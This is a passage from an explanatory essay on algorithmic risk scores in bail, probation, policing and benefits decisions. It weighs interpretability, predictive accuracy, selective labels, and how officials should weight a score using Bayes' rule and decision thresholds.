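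Green would replace these rules with a procedure that an agency must complete before it uses a tool. The agency first has to write a justification. Some uses lie beyond "red lines" and are out of the question, however accurate the tool. For the rest, the answer depends on how much discretion the decision needs and on whether the tool is trustworthy, which for Green means that it has passed rigorous and transparent tests on the task at hand:

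| | Decision needs little discretion | Decision needs much discretion |
|---|---|---|
| Untrustworthy tool | Officials decide, with the tool only where research shows a benefit | Officials decide alone |
| Trustworthy tool | The tool decides all or most cases | Officials decide, mostly or entirely alone, with the tool only where research shows a benefit |

Bail belongs in the right-hand column, because judges must balance risk against other considerations. Even a well-tested bail tool would need further evidence that judges decide better with it than without it. Green suggests that developers experiment first with members of the public, then with practitioners in a laboratory, and that the agency keep monitoring after launch. The agency would also publish its justification, and the public or an elected body would have to approve it. Cambridge, Massachusetts, already does something similar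 under a 2018 ordinance, which requires city departments to get the council's approval before they use surveillance technology.

Laboratory studies have limits, as Green partly acknowledges by asking for monitoring. A judge reading a made-up case does not face a crowded courtroom or worry about press coverage. Laboratory studies also cannot measure whether fewer children come to harm. Still, an agency that found no benefit in the laboratory would have little reason to expect one in practice.

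Green counts transparency about the source code, training data and development process as part of trustworthiness, but the proposal does not treat inspection as enough. Ozer and Hirsch make a similar demand in a Federation of American Scientists memo for state officials, *How State Leaders Can Put People First in AI Decision-Making* (2026). They complain that too many leaders plan how to introduce AI before asking whether to use it at all.

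### What a readable model costs

If readable models were much less accurate, Rudin's rule would lead judges to detain more people who posed no danger, or release more who did. Rudin calls it a myth that models must lose accuracy to be readable. On the Broward County data, the three-rule list and COMPAS have similar rates of true and false positives, although COMPAS uses more than 130 inputs. This is weak evidence on its own, because experts designed COMPAS without a standard machine-learning algorithm, so a list that matches it may still be less accurate than the best complex model. But Rudin also cites comparisons in which standard machine-learning methods and interpretable ones predicted reoffending about equally well, for many definitions of reoffending and types of crime.

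Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, explains why this should happen. Some outcomes are noisy, meaning that two people with identical files can turn out differently. For example, after a tool scores two former prisoners, one may get a job offer and the other may get into a fight. A very flexible model trained on such data fits chance details of the old cases and does worse on new ones, so developers have to limit its complexity. Many different models then perform about equally well, which the statistician Leo Breiman named the Rashomon effect. If the set of good models is large enough, it will probably include a simple one.

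The argument holds only if there is enough noise and the simple models are flexible enough to approximate the complex ones. Image recognition does not meet the first condition, because a photograph of a chair always shows a chair, and very complex neural networks dominate that field. A basic linear model may not meet the second, because it has to change the predicted risk by the same amount for every year of age, whereas the risk of reoffending falls with age and then levels off. Rudin therefore also counts generalised additive models (GAMs) as simple. A GAM fits a separate curve for each input and adds up the results.

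The strongest recent evidence that choosing an inspectable model reduces accuracy comes from *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*. Its black box reached an AUC of 0.917, against 0.900 for a GAM, which can be inspected. Given 1,000 pairs of cases, each with one case that had the outcome and one that didn't, the black box would rank about 17 more pairs correctly. The researchers conclude that their results lean against Rudin's view but don't settle the question. However, an AUC above 0.9 means the outcome was far more predictable than reoffending has been in independent tests, and Rudin's theory allows for a loss of accuracy when there is little noise. The result is a good reason to compare both kinds of model for each new task, but little reason to expect inspectable models to be less accurate in bail or probation.

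It also exposes a gap in Rudin's proposed law, which applies only where an interpretable model has "the same level of performance". A legislature would have to decide whether performance levels that differ by 0.017 count as the same. The weaker rule avoids this problem because it only requires the seller to publish both figures.

Being able to read a model sometimes helps researchers make it more accurate. Rudin worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, using records that went back to the 1890s. On a fixed set of data, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1 percent. The larger gains came when the researchers could read a model, notice that something in it made no sense, and correct the data.

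### Reasons owed to the person

Even if a secret model is as accurate as any readable one, the person it scores may still want to know why it gave that score. In Houston, a school district used a contractor's secret algorithm to rate teachers and to justify firing those with poor ratings. Nine teachers and their union sued. A federal court ruled in 2017 that the case could go to a jury, because without the equations and code the scores would remain a "mysterious 'black box,' impervious to challenge". The court did not order the contractor to disclose them. If the secrecy turned out to violate due process, the district would have to find another way to judge its teachers.

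Eric Loomis, who could check his recorded answers, lost a similar argument in Wisconsin. Coglianese and Lehr read the two cases together as leaving room for secret tools if the government can give adequate reasons using what it is free to disclose. Loomis could dispute the number of his arrests but not the points the tool gave for them, so checking the answers protects a defendant against a wrong entry but not against a bad rule.

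An accuracy figure doesn't help much here either. If 64 percent of flags are wrong, as in the example of the 1,000 people on probation, everyone flagged has the same reason to doubt the result, but the figure doesn't help any of them show that their own flag is among the errors. Someone who can read a points sheet can at least point out that a missed court date added two points to their score and that they were in hospital that day.

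Some scholars doubt that explanations can give people what they want from them. Babic and Cohen (2024) argue that an explanation worth requiring by law should guide people's plans, reveal the actual reasons for a decision and support judgements such as blame. Current methods of explaining AI often do none of these. Taylor (2023), in *Explanation and the Right to Explanation*, likewise finds that the reasons for wanting a right to explanation require something "difficult, if not impossible" to extract from automated systems.

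These criticisms are strongest against explanations added to a black box. A readable model easily passes one of Babic and Cohen's tests, because its scoring sheet is the calculation, but it does less well on the others. A prisoner who learns that his age and old arrests produced his score cannot change either, though he can plan around getting older. Telling him that "men of your age were often arrested again" explains the prediction without showing that he deserves anything.

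How much it matters that a tool can be inspected depends on how officials use its score. If they use it only to select a claim for a short check, the result of the check gives the claimant a better answer than the formula would. A prisoner who is refused parole gets no such check, because the board cannot find out what he would have done if released. He has little else to challenge besides the reasons behind the score.

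### Faults in the formula and faults in the results

Inspecting a tool can expose faults that a test of its accuracy would miss. COMPAS does not take the seriousness of the current crime into account. Judges are supposed to factor that in themselves, but Rudin suspects that many do not know this. A readable formula would make the omission obvious, whereas a study that compared scores with later arrests would not reveal it. In medicine, researchers noticed that their neural network for X-rays was responding to the word "portable" in the images, which indicates the type of machine. That shortcut might improve test results at the same hospital but could ruin them at a hospital with different equipment.

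Anyone who reads the three-rule list can see that it predicts an arrest for every man in the data aged 18 to 20, even one with no earlier offences. Rudin treats sex as an optional input, and many people would want to remove it. Testing the list only for accuracy would not lead officials to consider whether they should.

Long forms are also more likely to contain mistakes. If clerks make a mistake in 1 percent of entries, independently of one another, about 73 percent of forms with 130 items will contain at least one mistake, compared with fewer than 9 percent of forms with nine items. A single wrong entry can change the score much more on a nine-item form, which offsets some of this advantage. But the person scored, or their lawyer, can check nine items in a few minutes.

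Other faults appear only in results. As Kleinberg and colleagues note, a formula that leaves out race may still rely on a proxy for it, which one can detect by comparing scores across groups. A tool's probabilities may also be too high for a new population. The points are the same for the original and new populations, so only follow-up of local cases reveals the error. Results are also needed to show whether officials ignore good scores and follow bad ones.

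Inspection and testing will both miss some faults unless someone asks where the data came from. If police arrest one group more often for the same conduct, a tool trained on arrests will do well in a test that also counts arrests, and its formula may look sensible. Kleinberg and colleagues describe a related problem called selective labels, in which the files contain outcomes only for people whom an earlier decision let through. For example, courts never learn whether the defendants they jailed would have returned for trial. If judges released only the least risky people from some group, based on things they saw in court, the tool will rate the whole group as safer than it is. To detect this, an auditor has to know how earlier officials made their decisions.

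### The reply from supporters of a ban

Supporters of a ban can answer Rudin with her own example, because the three-rule list still singles out young men even though everyone can read that it does.

Kleinberg and colleagues would answer that all prediction groups people by what they have in common. If people had nothing in common, nobody could predict anything about them. An official who judges without a tool also relies on resemblance to earlier cases. This argument is convincing for bail, where judges have to make a prediction anyway, but less so where the state could do without one, as with the Dutch student grants.

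Smith (2025), in *If transparency is the solution, are we really addressing the problems*, adds a more political objection but does not ask for a ban. An office can explain why an algorithm refused someone's benefits without disclosing bias in the data, its source or the commercial interests of the company that built the system. People also need confidence and information to challenge a decision, and many do not know that they have the right to do so. This is a serious weakness in any scheme that relies on individuals to complain. It is less of a problem for Rudin's mandate, which would apply before an agency scored anyone, or for the kind of audits that Kleinberg and colleagues want, which would examine the data and the choice of outcome.

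A supporter of a ban can object to putting testing first because a more accurate tool may be a worse one. Green reports that critics of predictive policing and pretrial risk scores expect the basic injustice to persist "even (or especially)" if the tools improve, because better predictions make it easier to defend and extend a harmful practice. Neither Krishnan nor Coglianese and Lehr answer this objection directly. Krishnan wants people to ask about ends such as non-discrimination, and Coglianese and Lehr assume that the agency's purpose is valid, but none of them tries to decide which purposes are acceptable.

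Green's answer is that red lines come first and a good test result cannot move them. This also helps with a weakness in the second stage of the proposal. An elected council may approve a tool whose errors fall on a minority with few votes, and a right that depends on winning that vote offers little protection. But Green leaves policymakers to decide where most of the lines go. Green would ban predictive policing and facial recognition, while Amnesty International's ban would cover far more. Both accept that some tools should be illegal however well they perform, but they disagree about whether others, such as a tool for spotting benefit fraud, should ever be tested for use.

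## How well the tools predict, and how well officials predict without them

Amnesty International says that the data needed to predict crime or fraud well will never exist. Several large studies show how hard it is to predict what will happen to people, and they give an agency some idea of what to expect from a risk score. They aren't enough to decide whether the agency should use one, because an official who decides without a score also makes a prediction, which may be worse.

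### Limits on predicting people's lives

In 2017 hundreds of researchers took part in the Fragile Families Challenge, a contest to predict what would happen to American children and their families. The data came from a long-running survey of children born in large cities around 2000, many of them to unmarried parents. *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues, 2020) describes the design. Contestants received up to 12,942 facts about each of 4,242 families, collected between the child's birth and age nine. For half of the families they also received six outcomes at age 15: the child's school grades and perseverance, and whether the household had experienced eviction, material hardship, a layoff or job training. They had to predict these outcomes for the other half. The organisers kept some of the answers hidden until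 the end so that nobody could tune a model to fit them.

The organisers scored the 160 valid entries by a measure called R²:

R² = 1 − (sum of the model's squared errors) / (sum of squared errors from predicting the average for everyone)

A model that does no better than predicting the average scores 0, and a perfect one scores 1. The best entries scored about 0.2 for grades and material hardship and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. At 0.2, a model's typical error is only about a tenth smaller than the error from predicting the average grade for every child.

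A simple regression using four facts chosen by an expert did almost as well as the best entries and beat many of the others. The facts were the mother's race or ethnicity, education and marital status at the birth, and the same outcome (or something close to it) when the child was nine. The entries' predictions were much closer to one another than to the actual outcomes, so combining them helped little. They were least accurate on unusual cases, such as families that were evicted, which are the cases an agency would most want to find.

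Salganik and colleagues think these results should concern policymakers who use predictive models in criminal justice and child protection. But a tool can predict one person's behavior poorly and still be useful for deciding which files to open first, so an R² of 0.05 is not as bad as it sounds. In the earlier example of 1,000 people on probation, the tool had a typical AUC of 0.69. Its R² would be only about 0.08 if the scores of reoffenders and non-reoffenders followed bell curves of equal width. Yet officials who opened the 250 files it ranked highest would find 90 future reoffenders, compared with 50 if they chose 250 files at random.

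A seller of complex software would find the success of the four-fact model harder to explain away. That success supports Rudin's view that agencies should try a short, readable model before buying anything else.

Those six outcomes may have been unusually hard to predict. In *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset Poorly Predict Hundreds …*, Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues (2026) used the same survey to try to predict 484 outcomes, training up to 15,160 models for each. The median R² was 0.03, and for 31 percent of the outcomes the chosen model did no better than predicting the average. The chosen model's median advantage in R² over a regression using a single fact was 0.01. The most predictable outcomes tended to change slowly or steadily, such as a teenager's height, the household's income and whether the parents were married to each other.

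Agencies often predict weeks or months ahead instead of six years, and they have records on many more people, both of which should help. But they usually have less information about each person than the survey collected. They also have to apply a model to later years, when the old patterns may no longer hold, whereas Cantrell and colleagues tested theirs on children of the same age in the same year.

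More records may not help much either. *Births are difficult to predict even with rich survey and full-population register data* (Sivak, Cantrell and colleagues, 2026) reports on a contest to predict which Dutch residents would have a child within three years. Using government records on about four million people, the best model found 64 percent of those who had a child, and 55 percent of its positive predictions were right. A large language model that contestants trained on written-out life histories did slightly worse than ordinary decision trees. Beyond about 100,000 people, extra records barely improved the results.

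Models trained on a survey of about 1,000 people did at least as well, mostly because the survey asked people whether they intended to have children. A regression on the answer to that one question beat most of the entries. Agencies that look for fraud or crime can rarely use such a question, because a claimant who plans to cheat will not admit it.

### Why the errors remain, and whether they always will

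*The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks* (Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues, 2024) describes interviews with 40 families from the Fragile Families Challenge, held to find out what the models had missed. Many of the families had a child whose grades were far from the best model's prediction. For Charles, a boy at an online school, the model predicted a grade average of 3.15 out of 4, but he reported 1.75. That term he had been doing his lessons in the basement, where he played video games, and his grades recovered when his mother made him work upstairs again. A girl's grades fell after her father died and her mother became depressed. Another girl did better than predicted, perhaps because an elderly neighbour had got her ready for school every morning when she was small. No survey question had covered the neighbour, and the events that affected the other two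 children happened after the survey data had been collected.

Lundberg and colleagues divide a model's expected squared error into two parts:

expected squared error = irreducible error + learning error

Irreducible error is the spread of outcomes among people whose recorded facts are identical. Learning error comes from misjudging the average outcome for such people. A better algorithm can reduce only the learning error. Recording more facts can reduce the irreducible error, but it makes learning harder, because fewer people share each combination of facts. Even if all 12,942 facts had been yes-or-no answers, there would have been 2^12,942 possible combinations, far more than the number of people who have ever lived.

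"Irreducible" here means irreducible with the facts on file. Yan and Rahal (2024), in *On the Unknowable Limits to Prediction*, object to any stronger reading. They distinguish aleatoric error, which comes from real randomness, from epistemic error, which comes from missing facts, bad measurement or the wrong formula. To know how much of today's error is random, a researcher would have to know that the data included every relevant fact, measured perfectly, and that the formula was exactly right. Since nobody can know this, nobody can say how predictable an outcome will eventually become.

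Some evidence suggests that the limits on prediction can move. *Large language models predict cognition and education close to or better than genomics or expert assessment* reports that models given essays by people born in Britain in 1958 could predict how far the writers would get in education. For the Dutch contest, Sivak and colleagues simulated the luck involved in conception and pregnancy. They found that it would keep even an ideal model from perfect accuracy, but that it explained only part of the models' shortfall. That estimate depends on what they counted as luck.

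If Yan and Rahal are right, Amnesty International can't know that adequate data "will never exist". But an agency that wants to use a tool today still has to defend the errors the tool makes now. Better data would also require more surveillance. To foresee the trouble in the girl's family, the state would have needed to hear of her father's death and her mother's depression as they happened, and many people would consider that much surveillance worse than the errors.

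### The record of court tools

The evidence on tools for predicting crime is uneven. *The predictive performance of criminal risk assessment tools used at sentencing*, the review that found AUCs between 0.57 and 0.75, covered 11 tools. The Level of Service Inventory-Revised, a widely used questionnaire, had six large independent tests, with AUCs from 0.58 to 0.69. A tool for people under federal supervision in the United States did better, with an AUC of 0.73. The reviewers found no eligible tests of two tools, and only tests by the developers for two others. Small studies and studies with a developer among the authors tended to overstate how well the tools predicted.

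The reviewers found figures on calibration in only two of 36 studies, both of Static-99, which predicts sexual reoffending. In one, the tool predicted 90 percent more reoffenders than the researchers observed. In the other, it predicted 30 percent more, though that difference could have been due to chance. A judge who took the tool's percentages literally would considerably overestimate a defendant's risk of reoffending. This is a good reason to forbid courts to read out percentages that nobody has checked locally, but a weaker reason for a permanent ban, because an agency can follow its own cases and correct the numbers.

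### Formulas compared with people

In *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), the psychologist Paul Meehl compared clinicians, who weighed the facts about a patient in their heads, with formulas that combined the facts mechanically. In the roughly 20 studies then available, the clinicians hardly ever predicted more accurately than the formulas.

The largest later summary, *Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction* by Grove and colleagues (2000), covered 136 studies of health and behaviour. On average, formulas were about 10 percent more accurate than people. Depending on the analysis, formulas were clearly better in 33 to 47 percent of the studies and people in only 6 to 16 percent, with the two about equal in the rest. The gap remained even for experienced clinicians, and clinicians did worse relative to formulas when the evidence included an interview. A common explanation is that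 a formula gives a factor such as a prior conviction the same weight in every case, while the weight a person gives it may vary from day to day.

Much of that evidence comes from medicine and psychology, but the pattern also holds for crime. Viljoen, Goossens and colleagues (2025), in *Are risk assessment tools more accurate than unstructured judgments …*, combined 31 studies that directly compared tools with unaided judgement, covering 45,673 judgements in all. The tools predicted violent, sexual and general offending better, even after the researchers allowed for weaknesses in the studies. This is the best evidence against a ban that would return officials to unaided judgement, but it is not evidence against a ban that replaces prediction with something else, such as random checks or a rule that everyone facing a minor charge goes free.

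A well-known experiment seems to suggest the opposite. In *The Accuracy, Fairness, and Limits of Predicting Recidivism* (2018), Dressel and Farid recruited people online and gave them short descriptions of defendants from Broward County, Florida. The descriptions included age, sex, the current charge and the criminal record, but not race. For each of 50 defendants, participants predicted whether the person would commit another crime within two years, then learned whether the prediction was correct.

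| Who or what predicted | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| One participant, on average | 62 percent |
| Majority of 20 participants | 67 percent |
| COMPAS | 65 percent |
| Formula with age and number of prior convictions | 67 percent |

Slightly under half of the defendants reoffended, so always answering "no" would have been right a little more than half the time.

The conditions of this experiment favored the amateurs, although journalists often cited it as proof that algorithms predict no better than amateurs do. The amateurs saw a handful of relevant facts and got immediate feedback, which a judge never gets. Lin, Jung and colleagues (2020) repeated the experiment in *The Limits of Human Predictions of Recidivism* and got nearly the same result under similar conditions. When they removed the feedback, the algorithms predicted better than people. The algorithms also did better when both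 received a longer list of risk factors, apparently because people used the extra information poorly.

Dressel and Farid's result therefore counts against COMPAS, with its long list of inputs, but not against prediction by formula, because the rule that matched COMPAS is also a predictive tool, and a judge could apply it from memory. If a court is going to use a score at all, the result is a reason to choose one that the defendant can read.

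### The New York bail study and the missing outcomes

*Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), by Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, estimates what a tool could achieve in bail decisions. They trained a model on several hundred thousand arrests in New York City between 2008 and 2013. Judges there were supposed to consider only whether a defendant would return to court. They had released nearly half of the 1 percent of defendants the model rated riskiest, and more than half of those released missed a court date.

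The researchers simulated a system in which the model decided who went to jail. It could have cut missed court dates by up to about 25 percent with the same number of people in jail, or jailed up to about 42 percent fewer people without any more missed dates. Lundberg and colleagues cite the study as a reason for cautious optimism and note that racial disparities also fell in the simulation.

The difficulty is that nobody knows what the jailed defendants would have done if released, which is called the selective labels problem. Suppose the model would release a man whom the judge jailed. Other men with the same age, charge and record may have gone free and come back to court. But the judge may have jailed this one because he threatened a witness in the courtroom, which the file doesn't mention. If the model treats him like the others, it underestimates his risk, and the simulation counts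 the judge's sensible decision as a mistake.

The problem would not arise if judges' decisions were effectively random among people with the same recorded facts. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) states this assumption and points out that it can fail when an official reacts to something unrecorded, such as a person's demeanour.

The New York researchers found a partial way round this by using the fact that some judges are stricter than others. In an invented example, two judges each get 100 cases at random. The lenient judge releases 90 defendants, of whom 20 miss court. The strict judge releases 80, of whom 16 miss court. The researchers take the lenient judge's 90 and count as jailed the ten that the model rates riskiest. If seven of those ten missed court, then 13 of the remaining 80 did, compared with 16 of the strict judge's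 80. The comparison needs no guesses, because the court knows whether each of the 90 appeared.

This method can only test jailing more people than the lenient judge did, not releasing people whom that judge had jailed. To estimate the large reductions in jailing, the researchers had to predict how such people would behave from the records of released defendants with similar files. They tested how far their conclusions depended on this step and still found gains, so the result is hard to dismiss. But the evidence is stronger for choosing whom else to jail than for choosing whom to release, which is what mostly interests reformers.

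The simulation also assumes that the model's choice is final, but judges often depart from a score. It measures only an outcome that a file can record. By this measure, a judge made an error if he released a mother with a poor record of attending court because her children had nobody else to look after them, though other people might think he was right. The study is still good evidence that judges misjudge risk and that many people lose their freedom as a result. Opponents of risk scores have to explain how courts would avoid those mistakes without them.

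Selective labels affect many other tests, including validation studies of court tools. A benefits office can avoid the problem by checking cases at random, but a court can't release a random sample of defendants it believes to be dangerous.

### Forecasts of places

Police also use software that predicts where crime will happen, usually by marking small squares on a map for each shift. It doesn't rate individuals, so we can learn little about it from the evidence on risk scores for people.

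*Randomized Controlled Field Trials of Predictive Policing* (2015), by Mohler and colleagues, reports the most favourable trial. Two of the researchers had co-founded PredPol, which sold the software. In Los Angeles and the English county of Kent, the map squares chosen by the algorithm contained between 1.4 and 2.2 times as much crime as those chosen by police analysts. In Los Angeles, on randomly chosen days, officers received the algorithm's map instead of the analysts'. The researchers estimated that patrols using the algorithm's map reduced crime by 7.4 percent on average.

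Trials elsewhere were less encouraging. In Shreveport, Louisiana, Hunt, Saunders and Hollywood (2014) of the RAND Corporation compared police districts that used forecasts with districts that did not. They found no statistically detectable fall in property crime, partly because commanders did not all carry out the plan in the same way. In *The Philadelphia Predictive Policing Experiment* (2021), Ratcliffe and colleagues estimated that marked police cars reduced property crime in the forecast squares by about 31 percent, but there were too few crimes to rule out chance.

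The tools' hit rates can look very poor. The news organisation The Markup (2023) examined 23,631 forecasts that PredPol's software produced for the police in Plainfield, New Jersey, in 2018. Fewer than 100 of them, or less than 0.5%, matched a reported crime of the predicted type.

Some of this was inevitable, because on most shifts nothing happens in any particular square. Judging the software would require comparing its hit rate with that of squares picked by an officer or at random, as in the Los Angeles trial. But a police department also has to ask whether one hit in 200 is worth the patrol time, and whether residents of those squares will put up with the extra stops. In Plainfield the answer seems to be no. Together, the trials support neither the sellers' larger promises nor the view that it's impossible to forecast where crime will happen. They also don't measure the harm to residents,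 which is the main reason campaigners want a ban.

### Accurate predictions that do not help

A tool that predicts better than every official may still fail to improve outcomes. Wang and colleagues illustrate this with the student who is about to move to another city, and Liu and colleagues state it more exactly. Let Y(0) be what happens to a person if the agency does nothing, and Y(1) what happens if it acts. A risk tool estimates Y(0) and selects the people with the worst expected outcomes. To do the most good, an agency needs to estimate the difference, Y(1) − Y(0), and should select the people whom acting would help most.

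The two groups may hardly overlap. Suppose that 100 defendants have a 60 percent chance of missing court because they have nowhere to live, and weekly meetings with a supervisor would lower it to 58 percent. Another 100 have a 30 percent chance because they forget dates, and the same meetings would lower it to 15 percent. If officials have only 100 places and use a perfectly accurate risk tool to fill them with the defendants most likely to miss court, they will choose the homeless defendants and prevent two missed dates, when choosing the forgetful ones would have prevented 15.

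One American unemployment benefits programme scored claimants from 1 to 20 by how long they would probably need support, and those with high scores had to attend job services. Researchers built a more accurate model for the programme, but found that the predicted length of unemployment was generally unrelated to how much the services helped, so a better forecast would not have improved the choice of who had to attend.

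Liu and colleagues also studied Cook County, Illinois, where a table based on PSA scores recommended supervision before trial for higher-risk defendants. By their estimates, supervision reduced missed court dates somewhat more for riskier people, which supports the table's recommendation. But the reduction was smaller for Black and Hispanic defendants than for white defendants at similar levels of risk. A table based only on risk would therefore recommend supervision for some people even though it does little to help them get to court. The researchers warn that these estimates are too rough to base a policy on.

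Officials can still have good reasons to prioritize people by risk. Many people think a shelter should take the most vulnerable person first, even if someone else would benefit more. The effect of an action is also much harder to estimate than the risk, because nobody can observe the same person both with and without the action.

A forecast can be enough when an intervention works for almost everyone. If a cash grant keeps almost anyone from losing their home, an agency only needs to know who is about to lose theirs. Jail is similar in one respect, because a jailed defendant will be in court on the day. A risk score therefore comes closest to being enough when a bail court is deciding whether to jail someone, which is the harshest thing it can do. For milder options, such as reminders, counselling or supervision, the court also needs to know what works for whom.

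Two education projects show how much depends on what staff do after a prediction is made. At Georgia State University, a programme that combined data on struggling students with intensive advice raised graduation rates by seven percentage points in a six-year randomised trial. Wisconsin's statewide system for predicting which pupils would drop out had weak effects or none. An AUC alone does not show which of these results an agency should expect. But a caseworker who picks out the riskiest families by instinct has no better idea of which ones the help will benefit.

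## How much weight a score deserves in a single case

An official with one file open has to combine the score with everything else in the file. The rule for doing this, Bayes' theorem, is easiest to apply with odds instead of percentages. In the earlier example, 200 of 1,000 people on probation will reoffend and 800 will not, so before seeing a score the official should put the odds of reoffending at 200 to 800, or 0.25. The tool flags 45 percent of the future reoffenders and 20 percent of the others. A flag is therefore 0.45 ÷ 0.20 = 2.25 times as common among reoffenders, and that ratio is the weight it deserves:

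new odds = old odds × 2.25 = 0.25 × 2.25 = 0.5625

Dividing the odds by one plus the odds turns them back into a probability, here 36 percent. This matches the table, where 90 of the 250 flagged people reoffend. For someone without a flag, the ratio is 0.55 ÷ 0.80, or about 0.69, which lowers the risk from 20 percent to about 15.

The result depends as much on the assumed base rate as on the tool. An official who wrongly believes that half of all people on probation reoffend starts with odds of 1, and the same flag raises the estimate from 50 to 69 percent. A well-calibrated probability already accounts for the base rate, so an official who is given one instead of a flag shouldn't adjust for the base rate again.

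### Evidence the tool has already counted

Suppose the official learns that a flagged man has threatened a former partner since the tool scored him, and that among flagged people such threats are twice as common in those who go on to reoffend as in those who don't. His odds of reoffending double to 1.125, so his risk rises to about 53 percent. The counts give the same result. If 36 of the 90 flagged reoffenders and 32 of the 160 other flagged people made such threats, then 36 of the 68 who made threats reoffend.

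Now suppose the extra evidence is a long criminal record, which is also twice as common among reoffenders in general. The tool flagged this man because of his record. If the flagged people who will reoffend and those who won't have equally long records, the record can't help tell them apart, and the risk is still 36 percent. An official who doubles the odds as before counts the record twice and puts the risk at 53 percent. If a probation report then repeats the record and the official doubles the odds again, the estimate reaches 69 percent without any new evidence.

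Real cases often fall between these two. A label such as "high" covers a range of scores, so an unusually long record may still be a sign that someone belongs near the top of the range. An official who sees the exact score has less reason to adjust for the record.

Double counting can also favour the defendant. Wisconsin's corrections department warns that a young, unemployed offender who was first arrested at an early age and has failed on supervision will score medium or high on the COMPAS violence scale, even with no violent offence on record. The scale already takes a history of violence into account, so his score would have been higher if he had one. A judge who lowers the estimate because he has no history of violence counts that fact twice.

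The judge who sentenced Eric Loomis seems to have combined overlapping evidence in this way. He ruled out probation because the crime was serious and because Loomis's history, his record on supervision and the risk scores all suggested an extremely high risk of reoffending. Besides the 12 earlier arrests, the COMPAS report listed four new charges or arrests while on probation and at least five returns to custody while on parole. According to the developer's guide, the scores depend largely on criminal history. The judge later explained that the scores had "reinforced" his other findings, and Bradley accepted those findings as "independent factors". They were independent in the legal sense that they could justify the sentence without the score, but the history and the score were largely the same evidence about reoffending. The seriousness of the crime was a different kind of reason, because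 it mainly affects how much punishment someone deserves.

### Reasons to give a score less weight

An official who gives a score less weight moves back towards the estimate they would have made without it. This lowers the estimate for a flagged person but raises it for someone without a flag, from 15 percent towards 20, so distrusting a tool is not the same as being lenient.

One reason to distrust a score is that the person differs from the people the tool was built on. In *Ewert v. Canada*, decided by the Supreme Court of Canada in 2018, Jeffrey Ewert, a Métis man serving two life sentences, challenged the prison service's use of five tools, including Static-99 and the Violence Risk Appraisal Guide. Developers had built and tested them mostly on non-Indigenous people. The psychologist Stephen Hart testified that the tools probably worked somewhat differently for Indigenous prisoners, but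 he couldn't say whether the difference was tolerable or profound.

Such a change can greatly reduce the weight of a flag. If a tool flagged 45 percent of the reoffenders in some group but also 30 percent of the others, the ratio would fall from 2.25 to 1.5, and a flag would raise a 20 percent risk only to 27 percent. The Canadian judges pointed out that a tool could also underestimate the risk from members of a group, which would endanger the public.

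When an entry is wrong, the score should be recalculated, not just given less weight. If a clerk typed 12 arrests instead of 2, an official with a points sheet can correct the total by hand. With a closed tool, someone has to run the software again. The defendant can still check every answer, as Loomis could, but neither he nor his lawyer knows which answers affect the score enough to justify searching the records.

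The tool may also predict something other than what the decision is about. The COMPAS report on Loomis gave three scores, for pretrial, general and violent reoffending. The prosecutor argued that all three were high and should affect the sentence. But the pretrial score predicts how a defendant will behave while waiting for trial, and Loomis had already pleaded guilty. The other two scores are only partly relevant to a sentence, which is also meant to deter other people and to punish in proportion to blame. Bradley called using a risk score to set the length of a sentence "a poor fit".

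Finally, the official may know a decisive fact that the tool doesn't take into account. Meehl, the psychologist who compared clinicians with formulas, gave the standard example. A formula puts the chance that a professor will go to the cinema tonight at 90 percent, but the professor has just broken his leg. Nobody sensible would stick with the formula, because it has no entry for broken legs. Even if it had one, the data might include too few such cases to weight it properly.

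A broken leg is a good reason for an override because it is easy to verify and its effect is obvious and very large. In a probation case, the equivalent might be a stroke that has left a flagged man unable to get out of bed. But if people who reoffend seem sorry in interviews as often as people who don't, the ratio is 1, and seeming sorry should not change the estimate.

True broken-leg cases should be uncommon. Wisconsin's corrections department expected staff to disagree with COMPAS in about 10 percent of cases, or 100 of the 1,000 people in the example, because of circumstances that the tool doesn't pick up. Bradley cites only the department's own manual for this figure, so it is better used to flag unusual override rates for review than as a target.

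Reading the formula helps an official to notice some of these problems but not others:

| Problem | What the official needs to know | Does the formula help? |
|---|---|---|
| The score already counts the evidence | Which facts are inputs | Yes, and the weights show how much each fact counted |
| An entry is wrong | The person's true record | It shows how much the mistake matters |
| The tool predicts a different outcome | The exact outcome and the period it covers | No |
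| The tool works differently for this group | Results for people in the group | No |
| A decisive fact is missing | The fact itself, and which facts are inputs | Only the list of inputs is needed |

Much of the benefit of inspection therefore comes from an exact list of inputs, which a company could publish while keeping the weights secret. Broad headings such as "criminal history" are not enough, because an official can't tell from them whether a particular missed appointment is already counted in the score. The group results have to come from research on many cases. No official could have worked out from Ewert's file or the tools' scoring sheets how accurate the tools were for Métis prisoners.

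Discounting a score because the tool relies on groups is a common mistake. Wisconsin judges must receive a warning that COMPAS can identify groups of high-risk offenders but not "a particular high-risk individual". That is true, and it should stop a judge from treating a flag as a finding about the defendant's character. But the estimate of 36 percent already allows for the 64 in 100 flagged people who won't reoffend. A judge who lowers it further for the same reason understates the risk, which is the opposite of the error caused by counting a criminal record twice.

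### From a probability to a decision

A probability of 36 percent doesn't tell an official what to do. That also depends on how bad each kind of error is. If acting would prevent the offence, the official should act when the probability is higher than this threshold:

cost of acting needlessly ÷ (cost of acting needlessly + cost of failing to act)

Suppose a probation office thinks failing to prevent an offence is nine times as bad as making someone attend a needless weekly meeting. The threshold is then 1 ÷ 10, or 10 percent. Everyone in the example is above it, including people without a flag, so the office should arrange meetings for all of them or find a better way to ration its time. If a court thinks needlessly imprisoning someone is twice as bad as failing to prevent an offence, the threshold is about 67 percent. Then a flag alone can't justify prison, and neither can a flag plus the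 threats that raised the estimate to 53 percent.

In this example, a flag by itself can change the decision only when the threshold lies between 15 and 36 percent. An official may therefore give a score the right weight and still make the decision they would have made without it. In practice, actions often fail to prevent the offence, which raises the threshold further.

The data don't measure how bad each kind of mistake is, so someone has to decide how many needless months in prison are justified to prevent one burglary. When a developer or an agency sets the score at which "high risk" begins, and officials treat the label as a reason to act, the developer or agency has partly made that decision for them.

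### What courts and regulators say about weight

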